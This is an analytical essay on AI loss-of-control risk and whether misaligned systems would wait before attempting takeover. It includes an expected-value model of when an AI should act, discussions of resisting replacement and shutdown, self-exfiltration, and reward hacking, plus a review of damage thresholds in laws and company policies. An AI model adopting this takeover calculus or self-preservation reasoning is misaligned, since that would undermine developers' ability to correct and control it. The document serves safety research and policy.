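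If the range is wide, the developer's case depends on the claim that systems within it would wait. That is a claim about what a system would choose to do, whereas an inability argument is supposed to hold even if the system tries to cause harm. In Clymer and colleagues' four categories, the case has moved from inability towards trustworthiness. The grounds for trust are odd, since the system is supposed to be safe because it is patient enough to postpone its attack. Capability tests alone can't show that a system would wait, so the developer also needs evidence about what the system wants, how far ahead it plans and how accurately it judges its own chances.

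### Acting now or waiting

The case for waiting seems obvious when an AI has a 1% chance today and a 20% chance next year. It is less obvious if the AI may not be around next year. Consider a small model, which does not come from the literature and uses invented numbers. An AI cares only about taking over. It can try now, with a 1% chance of success, or wait a year, when its chance would be 20%. There is a 97% chance that its developers replace it before then. Waiting gives it

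$$0.03 \times 0.20 = 0.006$$

or 0.6%, so it does better by acting now. In general, if $r$ is the chance of replacement, the AI should wait only if $(1-r) \times p_{\text{later}}$ is larger than $p_{\text{now}}$.

| Chance of replacement within the year | Chance of takeover if the AI waits | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 10% | wait |
| 90% | 2% | wait |
| 95% | 1% | no difference |
| 97% | 0.6% | act now |

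Because the AI's chance of success grows twentyfold in a year, it should act now only if the risk of being replaced before then is above 95%. Even if replacement is likely, a risk below that level means it should wait. If its chance grew more slowly, a much smaller risk would be enough to justify acting now. For example, an AI whose chance rises from 1% to 1.5% should act now if the risk of replacement is above a third.

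*Can the AI afford to wait?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives several reasons why waiting to attempt a takeover might be risky for an AI. Further training could accidentally change the AI's goal, which the AI could consider as bad as deletion. Developers could also correct the goal on purpose or replace the model with a better one. The essay concludes that the first takeover attempt may come from a weaker system, and be easier to defeat, than people usually expect.

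Whether replacement is really so bad for the AI depends on what replaces it. The essay acknowledges that if goals change only slightly in training, the AI might accept the change in return for better prospects. It would then weigh how fast its goal decays against how fast its chances improve. In the model, suppose that a replacement has a 10% chance of sharing the old AI's goal and would have the same 20% chance of taking over. Waiting now gives

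$$(0.03 + 0.97 \times 0.10) \times 0.20 \approx 0.025$$

or 2.5%, which is better than acting now. A modest amount of continuity between models is enough to reverse the result.

Rival AI systems have the same effect as replacement. Sotala describes two systems that could each take over if they prepared for long enough. The longer one prepares, the more likely the other is to move first, so acting on a slim chance of success may be better than waiting. In one of his scenarios, "the wars of the desperate AIs", many developers build misaligned systems that are not very capable. The systems expect to fail, but expect to do even worse once a more capable rival appears. Several do catastrophic damage before people contain them.

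So far the model assumes that failure costs the AI nothing and that it has nothing better to do. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers both in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024). He first lists some preconditions. The AI has to plan, carry out its plans consistently, consider takeover among its options, care about outcomes in the world, and care about a long enough stretch of time for a takeover to happen and pay off. Whether it then tries depends on five things:

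- how much it values the world it would control after a takeover
- how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way
- how likely it thinks success is
- how bad a failed attempt would be for it
- how good its best option is without a takeover

Carlsmith argues that the classic case for AI risk assumes an AI so powerful that success is nearly certain. Such an AI can ignore the cost of failure, and even a slight preference for being in charge might be enough to make it attempt a takeover. When success is far less certain, the AI's decision is much harder to predict. He cites the old thought experiment of an AI that takes over the world to make sure it has produced a single paperclip. Even a 1% risk that people would respond by shutting the AI down and destroying the paperclip would make the attempt much less attractive.

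Adding a cost of failure to the model shows how sensitive the gamble is. Let success be worth 1 to the AI, let replacement without an attempt be worth 0, and let a failed attempt be worth $-c$. Then

$$\text{act now: } 0.01 - 0.99c$$

$$\text{wait: } 0.03 \times (0.20 - 0.80c) = 0.006 - 0.024c$$

Acting now and waiting have equal expected value when $c$ is about 0.004. If the AI minds a failed attempt even half a percent as much as it values winning, it should wait, since acting now has a 99% chance of ending in a failed attempt and waiting has only a 2.4% chance. Acting now makes sense only for an AI that sees almost no difference between failing and losing its chance to try. An AI that expects to be deleted either way might well see it like that.

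The AI's best option without a takeover matters just as much. If it could get more than 1% of what it wants by cooperating, a takeover attempt with a 1% chance of success isn't worth making, even if failure carries no penalty. One commenter on *Can the AI afford to wait?* argued that a weaker AI would probably trade, negotiate, seek legal rights or write in defence of its values before it considered a takeover that would probably fail. Its writings might influence people even after its deletion. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay put the value of such alternatives to a misaligned AI very close to zero, because its values would barely overlap with ours. The disagreement is mostly about what these systems would want, which nobody can infer from their capabilities.

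The argument so far concerns attempts to take over, but Carlsmith says that his framework also applies to more modest kinds of power-seeking, such as resisting shutdown, acquiring resources or copying oneself out of the developer's servers. Each has its own chance of success. An AI with a 1% chance of taking over the world might have a 60% chance of seizing a hospital's computers, and if it only wants computing power for now, it has no reason to wait for better odds of taking over the world. System A's nine days in the hospital network could be the result of such a plan. The waiting argument is strongest when applied to takeover attempts, but a system could cross a damage threshold in other ways.

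### Greenblatt and Kulveit on visible killing

Two AI safety researchers disagreed in 2025 about how much public harm weaker AI systems would do. Jan Kulveit proposed in *AI Control May Increase Existential Risk* that the world already has many ways to resist takeover by any single agent. The Chinese government, for example, would be hard to overthrow. He therefore expected that a misaligned AI that got loose would usually fail, and that moderately large public incidents would be a normal result.

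Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research disagreed in the comments. He thought it unlikely that AI systems would escape and kill many people until they had "a pretty plausible shot at success". He argued that a weak system would cause a public disaster only if its best strategy for gaining power involved a lot of obvious damage, which he doubted. He thought the best strategies were to sabotage work inside an AI company, to manipulate people so that a later takeover becomes easier, or to escape and attack only once the chance of success is high enough that attacking is better than waiting.

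Kulveit replied that he expected a basically smooth spectrum of incidents and accidents. He guessed that seeking power invisibly is much harder than seeking it visibly, so even quite smart systems would make mistakes in hiding it. He also pointed to Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which alarmed people outside the AI companies and gained supporters who wanted to set it free. Greenblatt did not expect more incidents like Sydney and doubted it had done much to motivate a response.

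Greenblatt has the better argument about systems that want lasting power and plan well. Killing people early would expose such a system and gain it little. But a "plausible shot" does not require near-certainty, and his condition for striking is the same as the rule in the model above: the odds must be better than those from waiting. A system that expects to be replaced could meet that condition at quite poor odds. He was also talking mainly about deaths. Sabotage inside an AI company could cost billions of dollars without hurting anyone, so it could cross a damage threshold stated in money even if he is right about killing.

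Kulveit's view rests more on a general expectation that accidents come in all sizes than on strategy, and he says he distrusts listing failure modes and reasoning from the list. This makes his view hard to test against Greenblatt's, and neither gave a probability for a failed attempt that kills people. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face. The incident fits Kulveit's view, but it killed nobody, so it is also consistent with Greenblatt's.

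### Systems that would not wait

An AI that waits until it can take over has to care about the future, judge its chances fairly well and want something that only lasting power can bring. Many misaligned systems might lack at least one of these traits.

An AI that cares only about the near future has no reason to wait for a better chance of success. One person who replied to Kokotajlo imagined a superintelligent AI whose only goal is to damage its own computer case within the next hour. It might be able to build powerful new technology later, but that would be too late. Its best plan could be to hack a nuclear weapon and aim it at itself. The example is far-fetched, but it shows that an AI with no interest in taking over could still do severe damage.

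Another answer described an AI that misjudges its position. It might try to take over without understanding that unplugging its machine would stop it, or destroy a data centre without realising that it runs there. The commenter put the chance of this general kind of warning shot, in which the AI does a lot of damage but defeats itself, at 2% to 10%.

Errors of judgement matter more when there are many systems, because one overconfident system can attempt something harmful even if most judge their chances correctly. Suppose that each misaligned system has a 1% chance of wrongly predicting that it would win, and acts if it does. If there are 100 such systems with independent errors, the chance that at least one acts is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. The calculation doesn't apply to copies of one model, which would mostly share its errors.

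Commenters on *Can the AI afford to wait?* disagreed about how rational the first dangerous systems would be. One expected some to break out early even when that was a mistake and others to wait when they should have acted. Another expected any system with more than about a 5% chance of permanently disempowering humanity to behave quite rationally, but agreed that less capable systems would probably do reckless things before then. For a takeover threshold, that concession changes little. For a damage threshold it matters a great deal, because the less capable systems are the ones at issue. (A system too confused to judge its chances may also be too confused to do much harm. But AI abilities are uneven, and a system could be excellent at breaking into computers and hopeless at predicting how governments would respond.)

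Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) gives the most concrete account of AIs that don't wait until they can take over before acting harmfully. *Fitness-seeking* is its term for a family of motives centred on doing well in training and evaluation. A reward-seeker, for instance, wants only a high score on its current task. The essay says that misalignment in current systems increasingly resembles fitness-seeking. These systems hard-code expected test answers, train on the test data or play down problems in their work.

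Most fitness-seekers can't wait for a later opportunity, according to Redwood Research, because the current task is their only one. They also often care too little about the future to mind being caught later. A reward-seeker that is about to fail might therefore make a brazen attempt to rescue its score. Low odds of taking over the world wouldn't discourage it, since that isn't its goal.

However, fitness-seekers are usually unambitious, and developers could easily give many of them nearly everything they want. They also have little reason to help one another, and one reward-seeker would readily report another for a reward. The chance of unauthorised action by fitness-seekers is thus high, but most of the actions are likely to be small. How much harm they do depends largely on the task and the access that comes with it. Cutting corners in a practice exercise spoils the exercise, but cutting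 corners while updating a hospital's medication software could kill people, even if the system has no plan to harm them or gain power. Redwood Research also argues that a reward-seeker told to "advance the frontier of AI capabilities" has more reason to undermine human control than one with a small, well-defined job.

The unambitious motives may not last. During use, one instance of a model might pick up an ambitious goal, perhaps because someone gave it an ambitious task, and spread the goal to other instances through shared memory or messages. An outsider or another AI could also get a fitness-seeker to help by promising it a reward. Once systems are powerful enough, even modest goals could lead them to take over, if force becomes the most reliable way to get what they want. One type of fitness-seeker, which wants to stay in use, has a reason to hide its misbehaviour, which makes it more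 like the patient schemer in the waiting argument.

Developers may make the waiting argument truer over time. When they notice misbehaviour they train against it, and Redwood Research warns that this selects for systems with longer-term and better hidden aims. Christiano had described a similar process in his 2020 reply. He expected AI employees to embezzle money, AI assistants to threaten their users and AI soldiers to desert. He thought developers would probably stamp out these failures gradually until only patient, treacherous systems were left. He gave a 10% to 20% chance to the alternative, in which all the systems want to take over and the only frightening thing anyone sees is a failed attempt. If he is right, early systems will do harm without waiting and later ones will wait. A developer then can't infer from the good behaviour of a late, well-trained system that earlier or less carefully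 trained ones were patient, or predict what a later system will do from the small misdeeds of early ones.

### Failed attacks and coups by humans

Christiano's question about humans has a fairly clear answer for mass killing: some people have attempted it even though they could not take over. On 20 March 1995, five members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group that expected an apocalyptic war, released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway. They killed at least 13 people, and thousands sought medical treatment. The group had no realistic chance of taking over Japan. Police raided its premises two days later, and Japan eventually executed its leader, Shoko Asahara.

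Aum had similar reasons not to wait. Its leaders expected a police raid and hoped the attack would disrupt it, so they had little to lose by acting early. They were also badly wrong about the world and their own abilities. Their earlier attempts to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin had killed nobody, and the sarin they used in the subway was impure because they made it in a hurry. The group was still dangerous for some years, even though it was nowhere near able to take power.

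The Spanish military uprising of July 1936 shows that the range can be wide at the level of a country too. The rebel officers quickly gained Spanish Morocco, Seville and Zaragoza but failed in Madrid and Barcelona. The government could not suppress them, but they were too weak to win at once, and the civil war that followed lasted until 1939 and killed around half a million people by common estimates. The rebels won in the end, so this is not a clean example of a failed attempt. But most of the deaths happened because the coup neither succeeded nor collapsed, and a choice between "too weak to do damage" and "too strong to fail" leaves out that possibility.

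Plotters generally do not wait until success is nearly certain. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne (2011), in *Global Instances of Coups from 1950 to 2010*, counted 457 coup attempts, about half of which failed. Their dataset records the outcome of each attempt but not the number of deaths, so it can't be used to estimate the average harm of a failed coup. That harm varies widely. The failed coup in Turkey in July 2016 killed about 250 people besides the plotters, while other coups fail with almost no shooting. The dataset also leaves out people who planned a coup but dropped the idea because they thought the odds were too poor. If thousands of officers did this for each one who acted, waiting is still the normal choice.

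The comparison with AI fails in several respects. Aum could not have conquered the world by waiting ten years, and no human group can expect its abilities to grow twentyfold in a year. Such growth is conceivable for an AI system, or at least for its successors, which makes waiting more valuable. Humans also never leave the dangerous range, because no individual becomes too strong to fail, whereas AI systems might grow past it.

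Other differences between human plotters and AIs suggest that an AI would act earlier. A human plotter who does nothing can usually return to a tolerable life, whereas an AI that does nothing may expect retraining or deletion. Most people also fear death and prison, and it's unclear whether an AI would have any comparable aversion to failure. In the model above, even a very small aversion to failure made waiting the better choice.

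Billions of people with different upbringings and beliefs produced one Aum Shinrikyo and many others who never acted. By contrast, a few companies train most of the leading AI models, and if a model is impatient, nearly all its copies will be too.

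## Which outcomes current laws, company policies and safety cases name

Few companies train the leading AI models, so a handful of laws and policies cover most of the systems that might attempt something harmful. When these documents deal with a misaligned or uncontrolled system, they rarely name takeover as the outcome to avoid. California, New York and OpenAI specify an amount of damage. The European Union's code of practice and Google DeepMind's policy describe a loss of human control but put no figure on the harm. Anthropic has written of harmful outcomes without saying how large they would be.

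### California's SB 53

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. It covers developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations and places most duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The archived text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines "catastrophic risk" as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

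- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- commits a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

The death and dollar figures therefore apply to a model that evades control, whether or not it achieves anything by escaping. If it gets loose, disables a chain of hospitals and loses all its access a week later, whether it crosses this damage threshold depends only on how many people it killed or seriously injured and how much property it damaged. Summaries, including the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), often give the figure as 50 deaths, but five deaths and 46 serious injuries would be enough.

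SB 53 specifies the size of the harm but not how likely it must be to count as a material risk. System C from the expected-harm example has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing 10,000 people, which is surely a material risk. System D has about a 1 in 500,000 chance of killing 5 million, and a lawyer could argue that this is or is not material.

The phrase "single incident" is also ambiguous. It is unclear from the act's definitions whether a thousand copies of a model that fail on the same day cause one incident or a thousand. A slow takeover, in which institutions gradually hand over their authority, may contain no single incident. A sudden takeover that killed or injured no one might still meet the dollar figure if the system seized enough property. It is unclear whether lost business counts toward that figure. According to the committee's analysis, a fall in the value of shares does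 not.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk but lets each large developer set its own capability thresholds. The developer must publish a framework describing how it decides whether a model's capabilities could pose such a risk.

Developers must report incidents that cause much less harm. They have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", which includes any loss of control of a model that causes a death or bodily injury. If System A were a frontier model, its developer would probably have to report the hospital break-in, even with far fewer than 50 casualties. But suppose a model copied its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to an outside server, and engineers deleted the copy before it hurt anyone. The developer would have to report this only if the model had deceived the developer in a way that showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. According to the California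 Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators had narrowed some incident categories to cases of actual harm, among other changes made to address opponents' concerns. California will therefore receive reports of failed attempts that injure people but of few harmless ones, although estimating the chance of an attempt requires data on both.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act started with a higher figure. The first version, signed in December 2025, used the term "critical harm", which Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) summarises as at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damages. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that amendments then replaced the term with California's "catastrophic risk". The law firm Davis Polk reports that the governor signed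 the final version on 27 March 2026, with effect from 1 January 2027.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same thresholds of 50 casualties and a billion dollars as California's SB 53, and the same clause on evading control. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while SB 53 gives them 15 days. The governor had agreed to sign the first version only if the legislature brought it closer to California's law, so the drop from 100 casualties to 50 probably reflects a wish to match California's rules more than a new estimate of the danger.

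### The EU Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is a voluntary code that helps developers of general-purpose AI comply with the EU's AI Act. It lists loss of control among the risks that developers must assess. This covers risks from humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", as quoted by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025). That description could fit anything from a loss of control that lasts a few hours and does no damage to a permanent AI takeover.

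The AI Act's definition of systemic risk makes some reference to harm but gives no figures. Such a risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or negative effects on things like public health and safety, and it must be able to spread at scale. Companies that sign the Code write their own criteria for acceptable risk, so one company could choose takeover as the unacceptable outcome and another could choose ten deaths.

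The Code's rules on incidents are much more specific. A company's deadline for its first report depends on what its model led to:

| What happened | Deadline after the company learns of its model's involvement |
| --- | --- |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
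| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

None of these deadlines depends on whether the model reached its goal. System A's break-in would probably fall under the five-day rule as a serious breach. The two-day rule might not apply, because engineers rebuilt the hospital's machines. Unlike SB 53, the Code covers a model that copies out its own weights even if nobody gets hurt. The European Commission also asks companies to record patterns connected to an incident, such as data on near misses, where a serious incident could have happened but didn't.

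### Company frameworks

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes how the company tracks dangerous capabilities. Version 2, published in April 2025, aims to prevent "severe harm", defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. This is also a damage threshold, but it is far higher than the one in California's SB 53. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means at least 200 billion, OpenAI's threshold is at least 40 times higher for people and 200 times higher for money. A failed takeover attempt that killed 500 people would count as catastrophic under SB 53 but would not be severe harm under OpenAI's definition. A company that managed only the risk of severe harm would leave out much of what SB 53 requires its framework to cover.

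The same version of OpenAI's framework describes how the company might show that a misaligned model is safe enough. OpenAI could claim that an AI agent lacks the abilities to carry out the relevant severe harms by itself. Because this inability argument is tied to damage, OpenAI would also have to show that the agent couldn't cause severe harm during a failed takeover attempt.

For misalignment, version 3 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) describes levels of "instrumental reasoning" at which a model understands its situation and can evade oversight well enough that DeepMind could no longer rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Stix and colleagues quote the phrase "undermine human control" from this policy. The levels specify a capability and the safeguard that might fail, but no amount of harm. DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro instead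 addressed "severe harm", which the external reviewers had to define.

The faulty CrowdStrike update showed that severe harm doesn't require stealth. A clumsy model with administrator rights over a hospital network could therefore fall below DeepMind's levels for misalignment but exceed a damage threshold of ten deaths.

The third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in effect since February 2026, provides for published reports on the risks from the company's models. Anthropic published an Alignment Risk Update for Claude Mythos Preview, which was released in April 2026. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026) quotes the update's main finding, that the risk of "significantly harmful outcomes" substantially enabled by the model's misaligned actions is very low, but higher than for earlier models. The phrase does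 not refer to takeover, and a takeover attempt that failed after doing great damage would fit it, though how much harm is significant is open to interpretation. A pilot report that Anthropic published in October 2025 appears to set a higher bar, because it concerned actions that contribute significantly to "later catastrophic outcomes".

Anthropic also described Mythos Preview as both its best-aligned model to date and the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. It compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but leads clients up more dangerous climbs. In the expected-harm formula, the chance of an attempt has gone down while the harm an attempt could do has gone up. Verma and Tkeshelashvili object that clients choose to go climbing, whereas people who depend on AI are more like passengers on a plane. Their objection is about who consents to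 the risk, and it doesn't affect Anthropic's point that a better-behaved model can also be capable of more damage.

| Document and date | Wording on a misaligned or uncontrolled system | What it names |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53, as archived by AGORA; enacted 29 September 2025 | "death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people" or over $1 billion in property damage, from a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" | A quantity of damage |
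| RAISE Act, New York State Senate text; final version signed 27 March 2026 | The same, with the numbers written out | A quantity of damage |
| EU Code, as quoted by Stix and colleagues; 10 July 2025 | "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" | A loss of control, with no quantity |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2; April 2025 | "death or grave injury of thousands of people" or "hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage" | A quantity of damage |
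| DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as quoted by Stix and colleagues; 2025 | "undermine human control" | A capability, with no quantity |
| Anthropic's Mythos Preview risk update, as quoted by Verma and Tkeshelashvili; April 2026 | "significantly harmful outcomes" | Damage, with no quantity |

### Misuse thresholds and misalignment thresholds

SB 53 and the RAISE Act treat harm from misuse and harm from misalignment alike. Both laws count fifty casualties the same whether a terrorist used the model to make a weapon or the model evaded its developer's control.

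The European wording treats misuse and misalignment differently. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has published the *Safety Security Framework* (2025) as an example of a company policy modelled on the Code. Its entries on cyberattacks and weapons cover attacks that a model might enable, including by making them easier for new attackers or increasing their potential impact. Its entry on loss of control covers what humans can no longer do to the model. An evaluator who follows the text would try to measure harm from misuse, but for misalignment would try to measure only how well humans can control the model.

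DeepMind's framework has a similar split. Its thresholds for cyberattacks and weapons refer to additional expected harm at a severe scale, while those for instrumental reasoning refer to control.

OpenAI uses the same definition of severe harm for misuse and for AI acting on its own, but its formal thresholds mostly cover misuse. Its framework sets thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. Version 2 lists autonomous replication and undermining safeguards separately as research topics. OpenAI says these topics did not yet meet its criteria for a formal threshold, which require a risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either sudden or impossible to remedy.

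The closest thing to an explanation for the European and DeepMind texts comes from an outside source. Stix and colleagues report that researchers don't agree on which capabilities a system needs to cause a loss of control, what smaller abilities make up those capabilities, or at what level they become dangerous. They instead recommend limiting where systems run and what permissions they have. For misuse, evaluators can start from known attacks and ask how much a model would help, but there is no comparable record of AI systems trying to take over.

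This better explains why policies lack a capability threshold for misalignment than why they don't state an amount of harm. SB 53 sets a figure of 50 casualties without specifying which capabilities would lead to them.

### Ranking events by severity and persistence

In *The Loss of Control Playbook* (November 2025), Stix and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research tried to supply the numbers that definitions like the EU's leave out. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of losing control of an AI system, but only 12 described the outcome concretely enough to estimate its cost.

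They rank events by severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which includes both preventing the AI from doing more and stopping whatever it has already started. A pathogen, for example, keeps spreading after people have deleted the system that released it. The resulting taxonomy has three grades:

- *Deviation*, mentioned earlier, is the mildest grade.
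- *Bounded loss of control* covers events that do great damage and are difficult, but possible, to contain.
- *Strict loss of control* covers events that are as severe and permanent as possible, such as human extinction.

The boundary between the first two is $1.4 billion. Stix and colleagues got this figure by adjusting a $1 billion threshold for inflation. The threshold comes from a 2011 risk assessment by the US Department of Homeland Security and other agencies, which used it to decide whether a cyberattack on data was a national-level event. The assessment's threshold for earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure was only $100 million, so Stix and colleagues chose the highest figure available. Their choice didn't affect the 12 scenarios, because even the least costly would cost $30 billion.

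The upper boundary is existential catastrophe. They found no numerical definition of it and drew the line for illustration only. Their graph converts dollars into a score from 0 to 100, with $550 trillion at the top:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\log_{10}(\text{dollars})}{\log_{10}(5.5 \times 10^{14})}$$

The lower boundary scores 62 and a $30 billion event scores 71. The scale is logarithmic, so each extra point means about 40% more damage, and a score of 100 means nearly 400,000 times as much damage as a score of 62. Eight of the 12 scenarios are bounded losses of control, and the other four involve human extinction.

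Severity and persistence are promising measures for comparing failed attempts with takeover. A failed attempt can be severe but people usually end it, while a bloodless takeover might hurt hardly anyone and last forever. Stix and colleagues' graph can't show this difference because they used the same cost estimate for both measures, which gives each scenario identical scores for the two. They acknowledge this and argue that the measures are close to equivalent for the scenarios they plotted. They also left human disempowerment out of the taxonomy as too uncertain, so a takeover that leaves people alive has no clear place in it.

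Measuring severity in money also hides the number of deaths. Suppose an escaped model kills 60 people and does little other damage. At an assumed $10 million per death, the cost is $600 million, which makes the event a deviation, even though it exceeds SB 53's threshold for catastrophe.

Stix and colleagues argue that deviations shouldn't count as loss of control under the EU Code, even though a literal reading would include them. Their examples are a coding agent that deleted a company's production database against instructions and OpenAI's Operator agent, which bought something without the user's consent. They point out that a systemic risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, and that each of their concrete scenarios costs at least $1.4 billion.

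The first point is persuasive for events this small. The second is weaker, because scenario writers tend to write about disasters, which is little help in deciding where a regulator should draw the line. The Code's reporting rules also start at a single death or a single serious breach. Stix and colleagues themselves accept that some deviations may be early warnings of worse events.

The *International AI Safety Report*, a review by a large international group of experts, defines loss of control in a way that is much closer to takeover. In the quoted wording, nobody controls one or more AI systems any longer, and there is "no clear path to regaining control". The definition requires the loss of control to persist but sets no minimum severity. System A's case would not meet this definition because engineers removed its access within nine days, and the patients' deaths would not change that.

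### Warning levels based on observed signs

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, by Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), has a scale that measures something else. It borrows from the methods that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. The scale looks for seven signs, including scheming, deception, resistance to shutdown and unauthorised acquisition of resources. It has five warning levels above a baseline of zero:

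| Level | What people have observed |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | No signs |
| 1 | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings about the same sign |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more signs in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5 | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised, corrections ineffective, harm at scale |

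Up to Level 3, the scale ranks how widespread the evidence is. Measurable harm becomes a criterion at Level 4, with no minimum amount. One unauthorised payment and a thousand deaths would both count, so the scale can't replace a damage threshold. It's also unclear whether a single disaster without earlier signs would be Level 2, as an isolated incident, or Level 4, because it caused measurable harm.

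The scale is more useful for estimating whether systems make attempts. System B's failed login would not appear in a record of damage, but it could count as a sign of unauthorised acquisition of resources. If similar attempts were found across many companies, the warning would rise to Level 3 before anyone was hurt. Developers could then stop assuming that weak systems hold off on making attempts.

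### What companies promise and what they decide

Policies and laws show what a company has promised and what it must disclose, but much less about how it makes decisions. According to the California committee's analysis, SB 53 sets no particular standards for the disclosures, and developers only have to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped that requirement. Companies may also redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish.

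The public sees even less about models in internal use. Large developers send California summaries of their assessments, by default every three months, and the state exempts these summaries from its public records law. Outsiders therefore can't read some of the most relevant assessments, since a misaligned system could do a great deal of damage inside a company before any release.

Published promises have some legal force. If a large developer breaks its own framework, New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. But the company writes the framework, and a vague promise is hard to enforce. If a developer promises to prevent "significant harm", it can argue afterwards about what was significant. It would have much less to dispute if it had promised to keep the chance of 50 casualties below a stated level.

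Even an honest risk report describes only what the company knew at the time. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before wider internal use of Mythos Preview as an agent. According to Verma and Tkeshelashvili, the company acknowledged that the most concerning behaviours emerged only later, during monitored internal use. The report records the review, but readers can't learn from it whether the staff who approved the model would have held it back if they thought a failed takeover attempt might injure 60 people.

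## Measuring damage separately from success in evaluations

The staff who decide whether to use a model rely heavily on evaluations, and evaluators usually report a success rate. That figure leaves out what the model did in failed runs.

Suppose evaluators ask two models to take customer records from a simulated insurance company. Model A gets the records in 3 of 10 runs, which would cost the insurer $10 million each time, and does nothing harmful in the other seven. Model B never gets the records, but in 4 of its 10 runs it destroys the insurer's claims database and its backups, an irreversible loss of $50 million.

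| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success rate | 30% | 0% |
| Mean damage per run | $3 million | $20 million |
| Most damage in any run | $10 million | $50 million |
| Share of runs above $20 million | 0% | 40% |

A developer who sees only the first row would restrict Model A and release Model B, even though Model B does nearly seven times as much damage on average. Model B also has the same success rate as a model that never gets past the login page.

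### Exploits priced in money

An evaluation can measure the dollar value of each success as well as the success rate. Xiao, Killian and colleagues did this with SCONE-bench, a test they built in a research fellowship with Anthropic. It uses 405 smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain, that real attackers robbed between 2020 and 2025. An AI agent gets an hour with each contract on a private copy of the blockchain, and it succeeds if it ends with a net gain of at least 0.1 units of the blockchain's currency. The researchers convert its gain into dollars at the exchange rate on the day of the real theft.

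Ten models together robbed 207 of the 405 contracts, for $550.1 million in simulated money. The models' training data might have described some of the thefts, so the researchers also did a separate analysis of contracts that attackers robbed after that data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together robbed 19 of these, or 56%, for up to $4.6 million.

Xiao and colleagues prefer to measure in dollars because attackers care about how much they can steal, and because two agents can exploit the same flaw with very different results. On one contract, GPT-5 took $1.12 million, while Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million by attacking many more of the places where the flaw occurred. A success rate counts the two runs equally. Over a year, the share of these newer contracts that models could rob rose 28-fold, from 2% to 56%, while the money rose 920-fold, from $5,000 to $4.6 million, though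 two contracts supplied 92% of that final total.

The researchers found no meaningful correlation between any of their measures of a contract's complexity and how much an attacker could take. The amount depended mainly on how much money the contract held. If this is true of other kinds of damage, evaluators can't infer the size of a loss from the difficulty of causing it, and a model's access may matter more than its skill.

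SCONE-bench still counts damage only when the agent succeeds. An agent that permanently locked all of a contract's money but gained nothing would score zero. Something similar happened in November 2017, when a user deleted shared code that many wallets from the company Parity relied on, freezing more than 500,000 ether, then worth roughly $150 million. The user, who said it was an accident, made no money from it. Even a successful theft can cost the victims more than the thief gains, since selling many stolen tokens lowers the value of everyone else's.

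Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *BountyBench*, used a different kind of price, the bug bounties that many organisations pay for reports of security flaws in their software. The researchers rebuilt 25 real software systems with 40 flaws that had earned bounties of $10 to $30,485, and tested whether agents could find a flaw, exploit one they had been told about, or repair it.

Ranking agents by the dollar value of the flaws they found sometimes gave a different order than ranking them by success rate. A custom agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet found two flaws worth a total of $1,025, while the same agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro found one worth $1,080. With DeepSeek-R1, it found one worth $125. The models are old and the samples are tiny, so the ranking is weak evidence of which was more dangerous, but the results are a real case of the reversal in the invented example.

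A bounty is a poor estimate of harm because what an organisation will pay for a report depends on its budget as well as on what an attacker could do. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their dollar totals leave out the harm from cyberattacks, which they found harder to quantify. Xiao and colleagues chose smart contracts partly to avoid this problem, because pricing an ordinary software flaw requires guessing who uses the software and what repairs would cost.

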